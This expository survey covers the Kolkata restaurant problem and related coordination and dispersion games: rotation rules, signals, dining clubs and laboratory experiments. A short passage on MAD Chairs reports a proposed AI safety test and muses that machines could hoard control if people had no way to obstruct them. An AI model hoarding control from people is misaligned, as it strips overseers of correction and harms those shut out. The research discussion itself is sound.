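The average number of days until everyone eats, counting the first, is exactly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. To see why, suppose k hungry customers choose at random among k empty restaurants, and consider their choices one at a time. If m restaurants are still empty when a customer chooses, she fills one with probability m/k, which removes the term 1/m from the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Each customer therefore lowers the sum by 1/k on average, and all k together lower it by 1. Since the sum starts at 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N and falls by 1 a day on average, it takes that many days on average to reach zero.

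The sum is 7.5 days for 1,000 customers and 14.4 days for a million. Under the greedy rule in *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence*, customers don't see the list, and the process takes about 2,700 days for 1,000 customers.

Chakrabarti and colleagues give a bound of about N days for this rule. This is correct as a worst case, because at least one more restaurant fills each day. The process would take N days only if all the hungry customers chose the same restaurant every time.

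When the restaurants are identical, it is still an equilibrium for customers who ate to return to the same restaurant, and knowing which restaurants were empty strengthens it. A customer who didn't eat now has at least a 63% chance of being served if he goes to a restaurant that was empty, compared with 50% if he goes to one where another customer is returning.

When restaurants are ranked, the list reduces what Chandan gives up to compete for the best one. Without the list, he gave up about one lunch on average. Suppose meals are again worth 10 at the best restaurant and 8 at his own. With the list, he expects 5 instead of 8 on the day he tries, a loss of 3. If he loses the draw, his old restaurant is the only empty one, so he can go straight back. If he wins, he gets 2 more every day. His chance of winning is even, so he expects to gain 1 more a day on average and makes up the loss after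 three more days if nobody challenges him in turn.

### Spatial dispersion

Alpern and Reyniers (2002) posed nearly the same problem in *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, five years before the first paper on the Kolkata game. They reversed a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people who cannot communicate try to meet somewhere in New York. In their version, a group of friends wants to spread out over the places where a visitor might first arrive.

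Each of n players starts at one of n places, chosen at random. In each period everybody sees how many players are at each place, and they all move at once by the same rule, which depends only on those numbers. The aim is to have one player at each place as soon as possible. No draw picks a winner among players at the same place, so none of them has a better claim to stay.

If everyone keeps choosing at random, ten players need 2,754.7 periods on average to spread out across ten places, one to each. Under a better rule, which Alpern and Reyniers call the basic simple strategy, a player who is alone stays put, and the others choose at random among all the places that don't have exactly one player. This cuts the average to 3.8 periods.

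The first two columns of results below are theirs. The last column gives results for the restaurant rule above. None of the columns includes the initial random placement.

| Players | All choose again at random | Lone players stay, crowded players choose again | One player from each crowd also stays, the rest go to empty places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.625 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 1.28 |
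| 10 | 2,754.7 | 3.8 | 1.93 |

Most of the gain comes from letting lone players keep their places. The draw then roughly halves the remaining time, because it settles which player in a crowd should stay. Without it, crowded players can't all head for the empty places, because two players doing so would move together for ever. In a large group, about 37% of the crowded players find a place of their own in each round without a draw, compared with 63% when the restaurants draw. A thousand players would need about 14 periods after the first placement without a draw, and six or seven with one.

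Alpern and Reyniers also let three players follow different instructions, for example according to their height. This cuts the average time from 1.625 periods to 5/6, the same average as for three customers when the restaurants hold a draw.

### When the crowds show players how to split up

Sometimes the pattern of crowds contains more guidance than the basic rule uses. Alpern and Reyniers write [3, 2, 0, 0, 0] for five players of whom three are at one place and two at another, with three places empty. Under the basic rule, all five choose among all five places. The players can do better by splitting the problem in two:

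1. The three players who are together choose among the three empty places.
2. The two players who are together choose between the two occupied places.

Each group now has exactly as many places as players, and players in different groups can't collide. The group of three separates completely with probability 2/9 and the group of two with probability 1/2, so everybody is dispersed after one move with probability 1/9, or 11%, compared with 4% under the basic rule. The expected time to full dispersal falls from 3.5 periods to 2.37.

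Alpern and Reyniers call such a pattern a dynamic focal point, after Schelling's term for an option that stands out to everyone. They prove that such patterns exist if and only if there are at least five players. Players may still fail to notice them. *Cognition in Spatial Dispersion Games* (2004) reports an experiment in which pairs failed to solve a dispersion problem that individuals playing against themselves solved with little or no trouble.

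Even four players can improve on the basic rule. From [2, 2, 0, 0], the basic rule takes 3.10 periods on average. If each player instead stays with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves only to an empty place, the average is at most 2.98. It drops to 2.67 if the players share a numbering of the places, because each pair can then target a different empty place.

Restaurants have names and addresses, so customers could also number them in a list. Suppose they go through yesterday's crowds in list order and allot each crowd of m the next m − 1 empty restaurants. The customer who ate stays, and the other m − 1 choose among the restaurants allotted to their crowd. In a crowd of two, the customer who didn't eat has only one restaurant to choose. By a rough calculation, 1,000 customers would all be eating by about the fourth day instead of the seventh or eighth. This works only if everyone agrees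 on the list and reads it the same way.

### Would the players keep to the basic rule?

Alpern and Reyniers consider two kinds of player. If all players want only to finish as soon as possible, the basic rule is an equilibrium for any number of them, provided that lone players stay put and nobody joins them. When the others choose at random among r places, one player who picks a particular place instead doesn't change the distribution of crowd sizes, so he can't speed things up. The rule is the fastest possible only for two or three players. Four or more could finish sooner by switching to a better rule together.

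Alpern and Reyniers also consider selfish players, each of whom loses one point per period for every other player at the same place. A player who joins someone who is alone has one neighbour, while a player who chooses among the r places still in play expects (r − 1)/r neighbours, which is less than one. They show that joining a lone player doesn't help later on either, so following the basic rule is an equilibrium from any position the players might reach.

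Letting lone players stay can leave someone hungry when each customer can reach only some of the restaurants. Suppose four restaurants stand in a ring, and each customer can walk to two neighbouring ones. Amit and a fourth customer, Dipa, are both at restaurant 1. Amit can also reach restaurant 2, where Bela is alone, and Dipa can also reach restaurant 4, where Chandan is alone. Only Bela and Chandan can reach the empty restaurant 3, but under the rule they both stay where they are. One person goes hungry every day, even though all four could eat if Bela moved to restaurant 3 and Amit took her place at restaurant 2.

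Zeng and Alpern (2026), in *Accelerating Network-Agent Dispersion*, study agents on a network who can move only to neighbouring nodes and don't know where the others are. An agent alone on a node claims it, and later arrivals have to leave at the next step. This rule greatly shortens the time to full dispersal, and the trap in the ring of restaurants doesn't arise because any agent can eventually reach any node. Giving all agents a shared direction of movement does little on its own in most small networks, but it helps a great deal once agents can claim nodes, because it moves the others past occupied nodes. With 100 agents starting from one node of a 100-node line, the two rules together cut the simulated time by 99%.

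### Dispersion games

The dispersion games of Grenager, Powers and Shoham also date from 2002 and allow any number of players and actions. Shoham (2005) reprints their paper in *Representation and Computation with Decision*. The paper's central definition is the maximal dispersion outcome, in which no player could move to an action that fewer others have chosen. When there are as many actions as players, as in the Kolkata game, each player has a different action in this outcome. With five players and three actions, the players split 2, 2 and 1.

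In a weak dispersion game, all players have the same preferences, and the outcomes they like best are all maximal dispersion outcomes. In a strong dispersion game, they also always prefer a more dispersed outcome to a less dispersed one. The paper illustrates the difference with three founders dividing up the roles of chief executive, operating and finance officer. They want all three roles filled, but if Bob would be a terrible chief executive, they would rather have him share that job and leave another role empty than let him do it alone, so their game is only a weak dispersion game.

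Grenager, Powers and Shoham then simulated players using various strategies, running each case 1,000 times. The table shows how the average number of rounds until full dispersal grew with the number of players, n.

| Strategy | What a player must know | Growth in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random until all are dispersed | Whether all are dispersed | Exponential |
| Fictitious play: respond to the others' past choices as if these followed fixed odds | Everyone's choices | Exponential |
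| Q-learning: estimate each action's payoff from experience | Number of players at own action | Polynomial |
| Freeze: choose at random until alone, then stay for good | Number of players at own action | Linear |
| Basic simple strategy and an extended version | Number of players at every action | Logarithmic |

Fictitious play uses the most information and is among the slowest strategies. Players who react to the same history in the same way tend to move together, and Grenager, Powers and Shoham had to add small random errors to the players' beliefs to stop them from cycling for ever. Strict crowd avoiding fails for a similar reason.

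When there are as many actions as players, the extended strategy is almost the same as stochastic crowd avoiding, which Ghosh and colleagues applied to the Kolkata game eight years later. The only difference is that players who leave a crowd can see where the empty places are. This lets every player find a place in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of n.

Customers may benefit even without the complete list of empty restaurants. *Emergence of Distributed Coordination in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2017) reports that limited information about competitors, combined with reinforcement learning, raises utilisation substantially.

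*The Saga of KPR* (Sharma, Anamika and colleagues, 2017) names the problems in both 2002 papers as the closest earlier ones, and adds that the Kolkata game with ranked restaurants has a more general structure. Grenager, Powers and Shoham did suggest a form of ranking in their "partial dispersion games", whose players also prefer some actions for their own sake. Their example is a man and his ex-wife who both want to go to the better of two parties but don't want to meet. They didn't define these games and tested their strategies only on players with common preferences, so the fast results in their table don't extend to customers who all want the best restaurant.

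## Can customers reach full use by a shared rule, without a planner?

If customers return to the restaurant where they last ate and everyone else tries the ones that were empty, they can fill a city of 1,000 restaurants in about a week. But if the restaurants are ranked, this rule may leave Chandan with the worst one permanently. With meals worth 10, 9 and 8, a rotation like the planner's would give each of the three customers an average of 9. In both cases every restaurant is in use and the meals are worth 27 in total, so neither the number of restaurants in use nor the total value shows whether customers share the good meals equally.

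To get full use and fair use without a planner, customers need a rule that spreads them out and then keeps them moving.

### The fair strategy

Ghosh and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2010 and called it the fair strategy:

1. On the first day, customers go anywhere.
2. A customer who ate at restaurant k goes to restaurant k − 1 the next day. One who ate at restaurant 1 goes to restaurant N.
3. A customer who didn't eat stays at the same restaurant.

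In the fair strategy, restaurant 1 is the best and restaurant N the worst, the reverse of the numbering in the paper's formula for customers who favour good restaurants. Customers following the fair strategy therefore climb one rank a day, and after eating at the best restaurant they drop to the bottom.

Suppose Amit, Bela and Chandan all start at restaurant 1, and Amit and then Bela win the draws.

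| Day | Restaurant 1 (best) | Restaurant 2 | Restaurant 3 (worst) | Who goes hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amit, Bela, Chandan | – | – | Bela, Chandan |
| 2 | Bela, Chandan | – | Amit | Chandan |
| 3 | Chandan | Amit | Bela | Nobody |
| 4 | Amit | Bela | Chandan | Nobody |
| 5 | Bela | Chandan | Amit | Nobody |

From day 3 everyone eats, and every three days each customer gets each meal once.

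The rule works because an empty place moves from restaurant to restaurant until it reaches a crowd. If restaurant 8 is empty today, nobody arrives at restaurant 7 tomorrow. If restaurant 7 has a crowd today, the customer who ate leaves and the crowd shrinks by one, which removes the empty place. Otherwise restaurant 7 is empty tomorrow, and the empty place has moved up one rank. An empty place can pass every other restaurant within N − 1 days, so it must reach a crowd by then. All the restaurants are therefore full by day N at the latest.

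Under rules like this, most customers eat long before the city reaches full use, even when N is very large. Ghosh and colleagues consider such rules useless for very large N because they take about N days to converge, which is too pessimistic about the number of people who eat. If customers in a large city choose at random on the first day, a new calculation gives the share of restaurants empty on day n as nⁿ·e^(−n)/n!, the same formula as for the share of food wasted when every restaurant has n meals. About 85% of the restaurants are in use after a week, 93% after a month and 98% after a year. Fairness takes longer, since a customer in a city of 1,000 restaurants needs 1,000 days to eat at all of them.

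### Would a customer leave the best restaurant for the worst?

Ghosh and colleagues admit that a short-sighted customer would find it hard to justify going from the best restaurant to the worst. They suggest that a customer who watches the others might accept the bad day to keep the rotation going, and they call for experiments.

If the others follow the rule, however, even a short-sighted customer should obey it. Once the rotation is running, Bela arrives at restaurant 1 on the day Amit is due to leave. If Amit stays, he has an even chance of a meal worth 10, for an expected value of 5. If he goes to restaurant 3, he gets 8. Never leaving is worse still, because customers who lose the draw at restaurant 1 stay there and a crowd builds up. By a new calculation, a customer who never left restaurant 1 would eat on 54% of days if there were three customers, and on about 3% if there were 1,000.

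A far-sighted customer in a large city can cheat better by skipping the bottom of the ranking. Suppose the values of 1,000 meals run evenly from 10 down to 8, so that customers who follow the rule average 9. Amit goes from restaurant 1 to restaurant 500 instead of restaurant 1,000. He collides there with the customer arriving from restaurant 501 and misses about one lunch before he wins a draw. He then spends 500 days in the top half of the ranking, averaging 9.5, and can repeat the move. With three customers, he would lose more from the missed lunches than he gained from the better meals.

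Ghosh and colleagues also offer an "asymptotically fair" version, in which nobody has to give up the best restaurant. A customer who eats at restaurant 1 stays there, one who eats anywhere else moves up a rank, and anyone who misses out goes to restaurant N, the lowest ranked. Once this has settled, one customer occupies restaurant 1 and the others move up towards it. When another customer arrives there, one of the two is chosen at random to eat, and the other goes back to restaurant N. Over time, all customers do equally well on average.

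In this version, somebody goes hungry on most days. In a city of 1,000 restaurants, at most one person a day goes hungry, so f is practically 1. With three customers, all of them eat on only one day in three. The average f is then 78%, and each customer averages 7.1 a day instead of the 9 that a full rotation gives.

### Punishing customers who break the rotation

In game theory, the usual way to deter cheating is for people who meet every day to punish it. Banerjee, Mitra and Mukherjee (2013), in *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and the Cyclically Fair Norm*, applied this idea to a rotation in which each of n customers eats at every restaurant exactly once in n days. They showed that when n is small, customers can sustain the rotation as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that they would want to carry out the threats that support it. The result also holds when the best meal is worth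 so much more than the others that customers would rather share it than eat alone elsewhere.

Two customers, Amit and Bela, choose each day between a meal worth 3 and a meal worth 1. Left to themselves, both go to the better restaurant every day and average 1.5 each. If they take turns there, they average 2. When it is Bela's turn, Amit could go to the better restaurant anyway and expect 1.5 instead of 1. Bela can deter him by threatening to stop taking turns, so that both go there every day from then on. Her threat is credible because going to the better restaurant is each customer's best choice if the other goes there too. Amit would gain 0.5 that day, but the next day he would expect 1.5 instead of 3.

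Whether he cheats depends on how much he cares about tomorrow. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit received tomorrow. Banerjee, Mitra and Mukherjee (2017), in *Kolkata Restaurant Problem*, give the condition δ > (V₁ − 2V₂)/V₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the better and worse meals. Bela's threat leads to the same bound. For meals worth 3 and 1 the bound is 1/3, so the rotation holds if a meal tomorrow counts for more than a third as much as the same meal today. If the worse meal is worth more than half the better one, as in the standard Kolkata game, the bound is negative and two customers need no patience.

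The general result behind such arguments is the folk theorem. As *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) states it, players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that gives each at least what they could secure alone. The theorem assumes that the same players meet every time, and its extensions to games with hidden actions still need a way to identify who broke the rule.

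These assumptions become harder to meet as N grows. Bela knows that it was Amit who turned up at her restaurant, but a customer among 1,000 sees only a stranger, who may have cheated, made a mistake or moved to the city. If everybody then abandons the rotation, 999 innocent customers suffer too. The reward for obeying is also distant, since each customer gets the best meal only once every 2.7 years. Ghosh and colleagues accept punishment as a solution when N is small, but they say, without proof, that customers cannot achieve the rotation in a decentralised way as N tends to infinity.

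### A traffic light for restaurants

Customers can reach full use without patience or threats if they can all see a suitable signal. The idea goes back to Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), which let players base their choices on events outside the game. For example, a mediator can pick a combination of choices at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tell each player what to do. This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey.

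A traffic light is the standard example. Suppose a driver who crosses alone gains 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes about one time in a hundred, gains 0 on average and occasionally crashes. A light that shows green to one driver and red to the other gives each an average of 0.5 and prevents crashes. The driver with the red light waits because the other is about to go. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham add in *Correlated Equilibrium* that the light is fair, and that players can get more in total this way than in any Nash equilibrium.

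Forges and Ray (2024), in a review of Aumann's paper fifty years on, describe one of his examples in which a mediator gives two players private recommendations. Each player gets 5, compared with about 4.67 in the best Nash equilibrium, but only because neither knows exactly what the other has been told. In the Kolkata game, by contrast, everyone can know the whole plan, because an arrangement with every customer at a different restaurant is already an equilibrium.

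A radio station could therefore do the job of the traffic light. Customers and restaurants have numbers from 1 to N. Each morning the station announces a random number r from 0 to N − 1, and customer i goes to restaurant i + r, starting again from 1 after N. If N is 3, Amit, Bela and Chandan are customers 1, 2 and 3, and the station announces 2, they go to restaurants 3, 1 and 2. Everyone eats from the first day, and each customer is equally likely to get any meal.

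No customer gains by disobeying the signal if the worst meal is worth more than half as much as the best. A customer who disobeys collides with exactly one other, so the incentive to disobey doesn't depend on the number of customers. If the best meal were worth more than twice as much as the worst, the signal would work only if disobeying were punished.

Forges and Ray report that the vast majority of subjects in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to tell why.

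It is debatable whether this solution does without a planner. The station has no power over the customers, but someone had to number them. Without those numbers, customers who all applied the same rule to the announcement would fill at most 63% of the restaurants on average. Sharma and colleagues similarly say that a device of this kind in effect acts as the central coordinator.

*Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* gets round the problem by having the players work out the meaning of the signal themselves. Its setting is radio, with at least as many transmitters as channels and a collision rule under which all the colliding messages fail. The signal can be anything that everyone sees and that keeps changing, such as a clock or the decimals of a share price. Each transmitter keeps a table with one entry per signal value:

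1. At first, every entry is a random channel.
2. A transmitter that gets through keeps the entry for that signal value. After a collision, it gives the channel up with a fixed probability.
3. A transmitter with no channel for that value listens to a random one, and can claim it if it is free.

For each signal value, the transmitters settle on an efficient arrangement, and the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of transmitters. The arrangements differ between signal values, so the transmitters' shares become more equal as the number of values increases. Engineers have used a version of this method in a working wireless network, with the transmitted data as the signal, and achieved two to three times the throughput of random access.

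Customers could learn a separate regular restaurant for each day of the week. Each Monday, a customer would return to the restaurant where he ate the previous Monday, or try another if he had missed out, and he would do the same for every other day. If meal values run evenly from 10 to 8, the typical gap between a customer's average meal value and the city's is 0.58 with one regular restaurant and 0.22 with seven. Learning would be slower because each weekday comes only once a week, so the city would need about seven weeks instead of one to reach 90% use.

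The radio scheme assumes that players are willing to cooperate. If a resource is free to use, one player can insist on it under every signal value, and the others do better to give way. This is called the "bully" strategy, and the proposed remedy is to make players pay for access. In the restaurant problem, a labourer who insisted on the best restaurant every day would miss lunches only until the others stopped coming.

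### What do the quantum versions add?

Three players who share entangled particles can also coordinate without talking, which raises each one's expected payoff in Sharif and Heydari's game from 4/9 to 2/3. Noise in the particles reduces this gain. The payoff is 2(2 + F)/9, where F measures how free the particles are of noise, from 0 to 1, so it falls back to 4/9 when F is 0. Sharif and Heydari (2012), in *Strategies in a Symmetric Quantum Kolkata Restaurant Problem*, found the same decline when they weakened the entanglement.

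A public device does better, because all three customers eat every day when they follow the radio station's announcements. A private device would do just as well. The quantum scheme needs an unbiased referee who prepares the particles and hands them out before the game. The same referee could instead shuffle sealed envelopes containing the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and give one to each player. Sharif and Heydari note that another entangled state would guarantee every player a unique choice, but they set it aside because the result would resemble a classical game with unrestricted communication. The envelopes would also guarantee unique choices, with no communication between the players.

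*Many-player entangled state solutions in game theory problems* (2009) extends the idea to N customers. Each measures one particle from a shared state, and the results always assign them to N different restaurants, with each customer equally likely to get a restaurant of any rank. The paper calls this superior to the classical solution, by which it means independent random choice. Dealing the customers numbered cards from a shuffled pack would give the same result.

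### Turn-taking and caste in MAD Chairs

The Kolkata game has a meal for everyone, but MAD Chairs has more players than chairs, and players who pick the same chair all lose, so someone must lose every round. Santos-Lang and Homan ask which rule for choosing the losers would survive among intelligent players.

Two such rules, caste and turn-taking, rank players by "debt", which is roughly how often a player has won while others lost, with more weight on wins against players who were expected to win. The caste rule gives chairs of their own to the players with the most debt, while turn-taking gives them to the players with the least. With five players and four chairs, three players win each round and two collide at the fourth chair. The same three win every round under the caste rule, but under turn-taking the winners change and everybody wins 60% of the time.

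Santos-Lang and Homan conclude that turn-taking outperforms caste, but their proof doesn't fully support this. It shows that the lowest-ranked caste player does worse than he would if everyone took turns. It doesn't show that he gains by switching alone, and the next step assumes that the remaining caste players would switch if he did. Elsewhere they say that a player who leaves either rule while everyone else follows it is at a disadvantage. Both rules can therefore last once they are in place, and the three players who always win under caste have no obvious reason to switch.

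The proof also covers only these two rules. Santos-Lang and Homan discuss a third, "gaslighting", in which a coalition shuts out the other players by deliberately colliding with them. With five players and four chairs, if four players do this and secretly reshuffle their chairs each round so that the fifth can't retaliate, each of the four wins 75% of the time, compared with 60% under turn-taking. With six players, gaslighting and turn-taking give equal results, and with seven, coalition members win only 25% of the time, compared with 43% under turn-taking. Turn-taking also does better with five players if they can choose to sit out a round, because everyone can then win 80% of the time.

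Santos-Lang and Homan propose a tournament but have not held it, because they judged the language models of the time too weak for the results to mean much. It would run on public websites with leaderboards, where anyone could train AI players to challenge the current champions. Self-driving cars and other systems would look up the winning strategy before making similar decisions.

Santos-Lang and Homan ran a preliminary test on five language models that were current in early 2025, and judged that all five failed. Each model was shown three rounds of a game with five players and four buttons, then had to recommend a button for every player in each following round. GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B-Preview did not maximize the number of winners. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a caste rule, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking produced a fixed rotation. DeepSeek-V3 found a rule but could not justify it convincingly.

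Whether Gemini failed is debatable, since a fixed rotation gives everyone an equal share and the planner's schedule in the Kolkata game is a fixed rotation. The objection is that somebody must decide who starts and what happens when players come and go, and that players can exploit a schedule that keeps no record of past favours. This criticism is fair for a city where customers keep arriving and leaving, but less fair for a fixed group of three.

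Santos-Lang and Homan intend the test as a safety check. They want AI systems to master a harmless version of the game before anyone trusts them with a serious one, such as sharing control between machines and people. They argue that machines that hoarded control would be playing badly, but that follows only if the people who lose out can spoil the winners' gains. If people had no way to obstruct the machines, it would be a different game.

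### Dining clubs

A group of customers can also coordinate among themselves while everyone else chooses at random. Harlalka, Belmonte and Griffin (2023) call such a group a dining club in *Stability of Dining Clubs in the Kolkata Paise Problem*. In their model, all restaurants are equally good, and club members always go to different ones.

Suppose half of a large city's customers belong to one club. A member never meets another member and meets half an outsider on average, so he is in the same position as a random customer in a city with one customer for every two restaurants. His chance of eating is (1 − e^(−0.5))/0.5, or 79%. A restaurant gets no member with probability 0.5 and no outsider with probability e^(−0.5), or 0.61, so 30% of restaurants are empty and 70% are in use. This means 70% of all customers eat, and since members eat 79% of the time, outsiders must eat 61% of the time.

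The same formulas give the results for other sizes of club.

| Share of customers in the club | Members who eat | Outsiders who eat | Restaurants in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 63% | 63% |
| 25% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
| 50% | 79% | 61% | 70% |
| 75% | 88% | 57% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% | 53% | 91% |

Members do better than outsiders whatever the size of the club, so customers have a reason to join. Harlalka and colleagues assume that each group grows in proportion to how often its members eat, and find that even a small club eventually includes every customer. Growth is slow at first, because a tiny club prevents hardly any collisions. As the club grows, its members leave fewer restaurants empty, so an outsider's chance of eating falls towards 50%. That is the chance for a lone outsider, who always finds a member at his restaurant.

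Members also have reason to follow the club's instructions. In a half-sized club, a member who ignored them and picked at random would meet another member half the time, and his chance of eating would fall from 79% to the outsiders' 61%. The club's list is a correlated equilibrium for part of the city. Once everybody has joined, it is the same as the dictated solution, except that customers chose to follow it.

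### How free-riding destroys a club

Some members still lose a draw to an outsider and go hungry. Harlalka and colleagues let the club insure them with a food tax. Each member who eats gives up a share of the meal, and the club divides the collected food among the members who missed out. If half of all customers belong to the club, a tax of 21% gives every member 79% of a meal each day, the same as the average without the tax.

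Outsiders can cheat by posing as members to take the shared food. Suppose every hungry outsider does this. If the club includes half the customers, hungry outsiders outnumber hungry members almost two to one, and each portion shrinks to 28% of a meal. Members then average 68% of a meal and outsiders 72%. Because most of the food members give up as tax goes to outsiders, members leave, and the club's position worsens as it shrinks.

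With 70% of customers in the club, members average 80% and outsiders 73%, so the club keeps growing despite the cheats. The tipping point is 57.7% membership. If fewer of the hungry outsiders cheat, a smaller club can survive. Harlalka and colleagues also let the number of cheats change as customers copy whoever is eating better, and again either everybody joins the club or the club disappears and only would-be freeloaders remain.

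The weakness comes from sharing food, which members don't need to do in order to coordinate. The tax doesn't change their average payoff, so a club that only told its members where to go would do just as well on average, and there would be no shared food to steal. It would still have to keep its list from outsiders, who could use it to find restaurants without a member.

Harlalka and Griffin studied two rival clubs that together include every customer. If a club has a share β of the customers, its members eat with probability (1 + β)/2. In a 60–40 split, members of the larger club eat 80% of the time and members of the smaller one 70%, so the larger club attracts more members. However, customers may be loyal and switch only when the difference exceeds some tolerance.

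In simulations with 100 and 200 customers, the clubs started out equal and customers compared their success over 100-day periods. One club usually took over when the tolerance was below about 0.185, and both survived when it was higher. Members of equal clubs all have a 75% chance of eating, so at first only luck can make one customer look more successful than another. Over 100 days, luck typically produces a gap of about 0.06 between two customers' success rates. The threshold is about three times that gap, and would presumably be lower if customers compared longer records.

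When both clubs shared food, sharing evened out luck within each club, and both survived at much lower tolerances. When only one club shared, that club had a slight advantage at tolerances between 0.12 and 0.14, which Harlalka and Griffin could not fully explain. The advantage disappeared when hungry members of the other club cheated by taking a portion. Even when they did so only 2.5% of the time, the club that shared often died out at low tolerances, and it died out more often at 5%.

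## Do people and language models avoid one another better than chance?

Clubs, signals and turn-taking all depend on customers following a rule. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people can also avoid one another without any prior agreement.

The baseline for judging people and language models is random choice. If two players choose among m options independently, and each picks option i with probability p_i, they collide with probability p_1² + p_2² + … + p_m². This probability is smallest when all the options are equally likely, and it then equals 1/m. Strangers who follow the same rule collide at least half the time with two options and at least a quarter of the time with four. To do better, they need something that tells them apart or links their choices. When some options are better than others, the baseline is the mixed equilibrium, which has more collisions than uniform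 random choice.

### Buyers choosing among sellers

In *A Market with Frictions in the Matching Process*, Cason and Noussair (2004) ran a laboratory market that works much like the Kolkata game with prices added. The players were 95 students at Purdue University. Each seller had one unit and posted a price. A buyer who got a unit earned 1,000 francs, the laboratory's currency, minus the price. Buyers saw all the prices and then picked a seller without knowing which sellers the others were picking. If several picked the same seller, a random draw decided who got the unit, as in the Kolkata game.

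Each market had five people, either three buyers and two sellers or two buyers and three sellers. A session lasted 50 periods, and the computer reshuffled the groups every period so that nobody could build up a history with the same people.

If n buyers choose at random among m sellers, the expected number of sales is m(1 − (1 − 1/m)^n), the same formula that gives 63% for the restaurants. Either kind of market could sell at most two units.

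| Market | Expected sales under random choice | Average sales in the two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 buyers, 2 sellers | 1.75 | 1.62 and 1.68 |
| 2 buyers, 3 sellers | 1.67 | 1.68 and 1.59 |

Buyers did no better than chance, and slightly worse when there were two sellers. Prices explain most of the shortfall, because a cheaper seller attracts a crowd just as a better restaurant does, and buyers in the two-seller markets faced equal prices in fewer than 9% of periods. Cason and Noussair calculated the mixed equilibrium for the prices that buyers actually faced. In that equilibrium, all three buyers pick the same seller 36% of the time, compared with 25% at equal prices. The student buyers did so 35% of the time.

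Individual buyers followed the equilibrium less closely. When the equilibrium probability of going to the cheaper seller was 55%, they went there 62% of the time, and when it was 86%, they went only 69% of the time. In the two-seller markets, they also tended to avoid the cheaper seller if many buyers had gone there in the previous period. This form of crowd avoidance was of little use because the previous period's buyers were mostly different people.

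### Groups that stay together

In *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012) kept the same two or three students together for a whole match. In every round, each player claimed one of a set of prizes, such as 30, 20 and 10 points for three players. Players got the prizes they claimed only if all the claims differed. Otherwise the whole group got nothing, including any player who had chosen alone, which is harsher than either of the restaurant rules. Each session had ten matches with newly drawn groups, and a match lasted 20 rounds in some sessions and a random number in others.

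Until a group first succeeds, its members have no way to tell themselves apart, so their best chance of success in a round is 1/2 for a pair and 6/27, or 22%, for a trio. After a success, each player has a different prize, and the group can use that to decide who claims which prize next.

| Groups | What players saw | Best chance under a common rule | Estimated chance per round before the first success | Successful rounds afterwards |
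|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (5 sessions) | Enough to work out the other's choice | 50% | 40–65% | 93% |
| Trios (3 sessions) | Only their own payoff | 22% | 12–20% | 34% |
| Trios (5 sessions) | Their own payoff and, after the first success, everyone's choices | 22% | 17–23% | 68% |

Before the first success, most groups did about as well as random choice allows, or a little worse. The exception was a session in which pairs succeeded 65% of the time. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that players may have kept their roles from the previous match, so that someone who had last claimed the higher prize claimed it again. With ten people in that session, this could have raised the success rate to 56% at most, so Kuzmics and colleagues attribute the rest to luck.

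The pairs also succeeded far more often than they would in the equilibrium of a single round. With prizes of 30 and 1, each player in that equilibrium claims the 30 with probability 30/31, and the pair succeeds 6% of the time. The estimated success rate in the session with these prizes was 45%. Players who expect to take turns later have little reason to fight over who goes first, so they can choose almost at random.

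After their first success, 81% of pairs alternated perfectly until the end of the match, coordinating only through their choices. This is good evidence that the turn-taking norm can arise without a planner, at least between two people.

Trios found it harder, partly because they had more than one possible rotation to agree on. A player who saw only a payoff of zero also couldn't tell which players had claimed the same prize. Among trios whose players could see one another's choices, 30% kept up a perfect rotation or swap after their first success, compared with 3% of the others. With prizes of 30, 20 and 10, two players in every successful trio swapped the 30 and the 10 each round while the third kept the 20, so everyone averaged 20.

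None of these experiments used the Kolkata game or had more than five people in a group. These groups could start a rotation after one round in which everyone's claims happened to differ, which a thousand customers would practically never have. But a customer who eats has a reason to return whatever happens at the other restaurants, whereas a player in these groups got nothing unless everyone's claims differed.

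### When everyone notices the same option

Even restaurants with identical food have names, signs and positions, and these can draw people to the same place.

Lottery winners share the jackpot, so players do best with numbers that few others choose, but many players sometimes pick the same ones. *The Lottery Player's Fallacy* (Wolff, 2021) gives two examples from Germany. In June 1977, 205 people shared a jackpot after betting on the previous week's winning numbers from the Dutch lottery. In October 1997, 124 winners had marked the same U-shaped pattern on their tickets.

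Wolff then combined data from more than 2,000 participants in two-player games. Each player chose one of four labelled boxes, for example one marked B and three marked A. Both players won by choosing the same box in some games and different boxes in others. In hide-and-seek, the seeker won if the choices matched and the hider won if they didn't. Wolff compared these choices with a simple bet, in which a person picked a box and won more if the roll of a die selected it.

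Hiders and seekers were both drawn to the boxes that people liked to bet on. In each role, the most popular box matched the most popular bet for 94% of the sets of labels, although a hider should avoid any box that seekers favour. The evidence is weaker for the game in which both players want to differ, which is the closest to the restaurant problem. In that game, the most popular box matched for half of the sets, compared with a quarter expected by chance, and the overall correlation with betting was small enough to be a coincidence. Wolff suggests that people who see no reason to prefer any option stop thinking about the other player and choose as they would in a bet. Wolff found no sign that others took advantage of this.

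Level-k theory, a rival explanation, assumes that people think different numbers of steps ahead. Suppose four boxes read "love", "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Someone who expects others to be drawn to "love" avoids it, and someone who expects others to avoid it chooses it. If people differed in this way, their choices would spread out, which could help them avoid one another.

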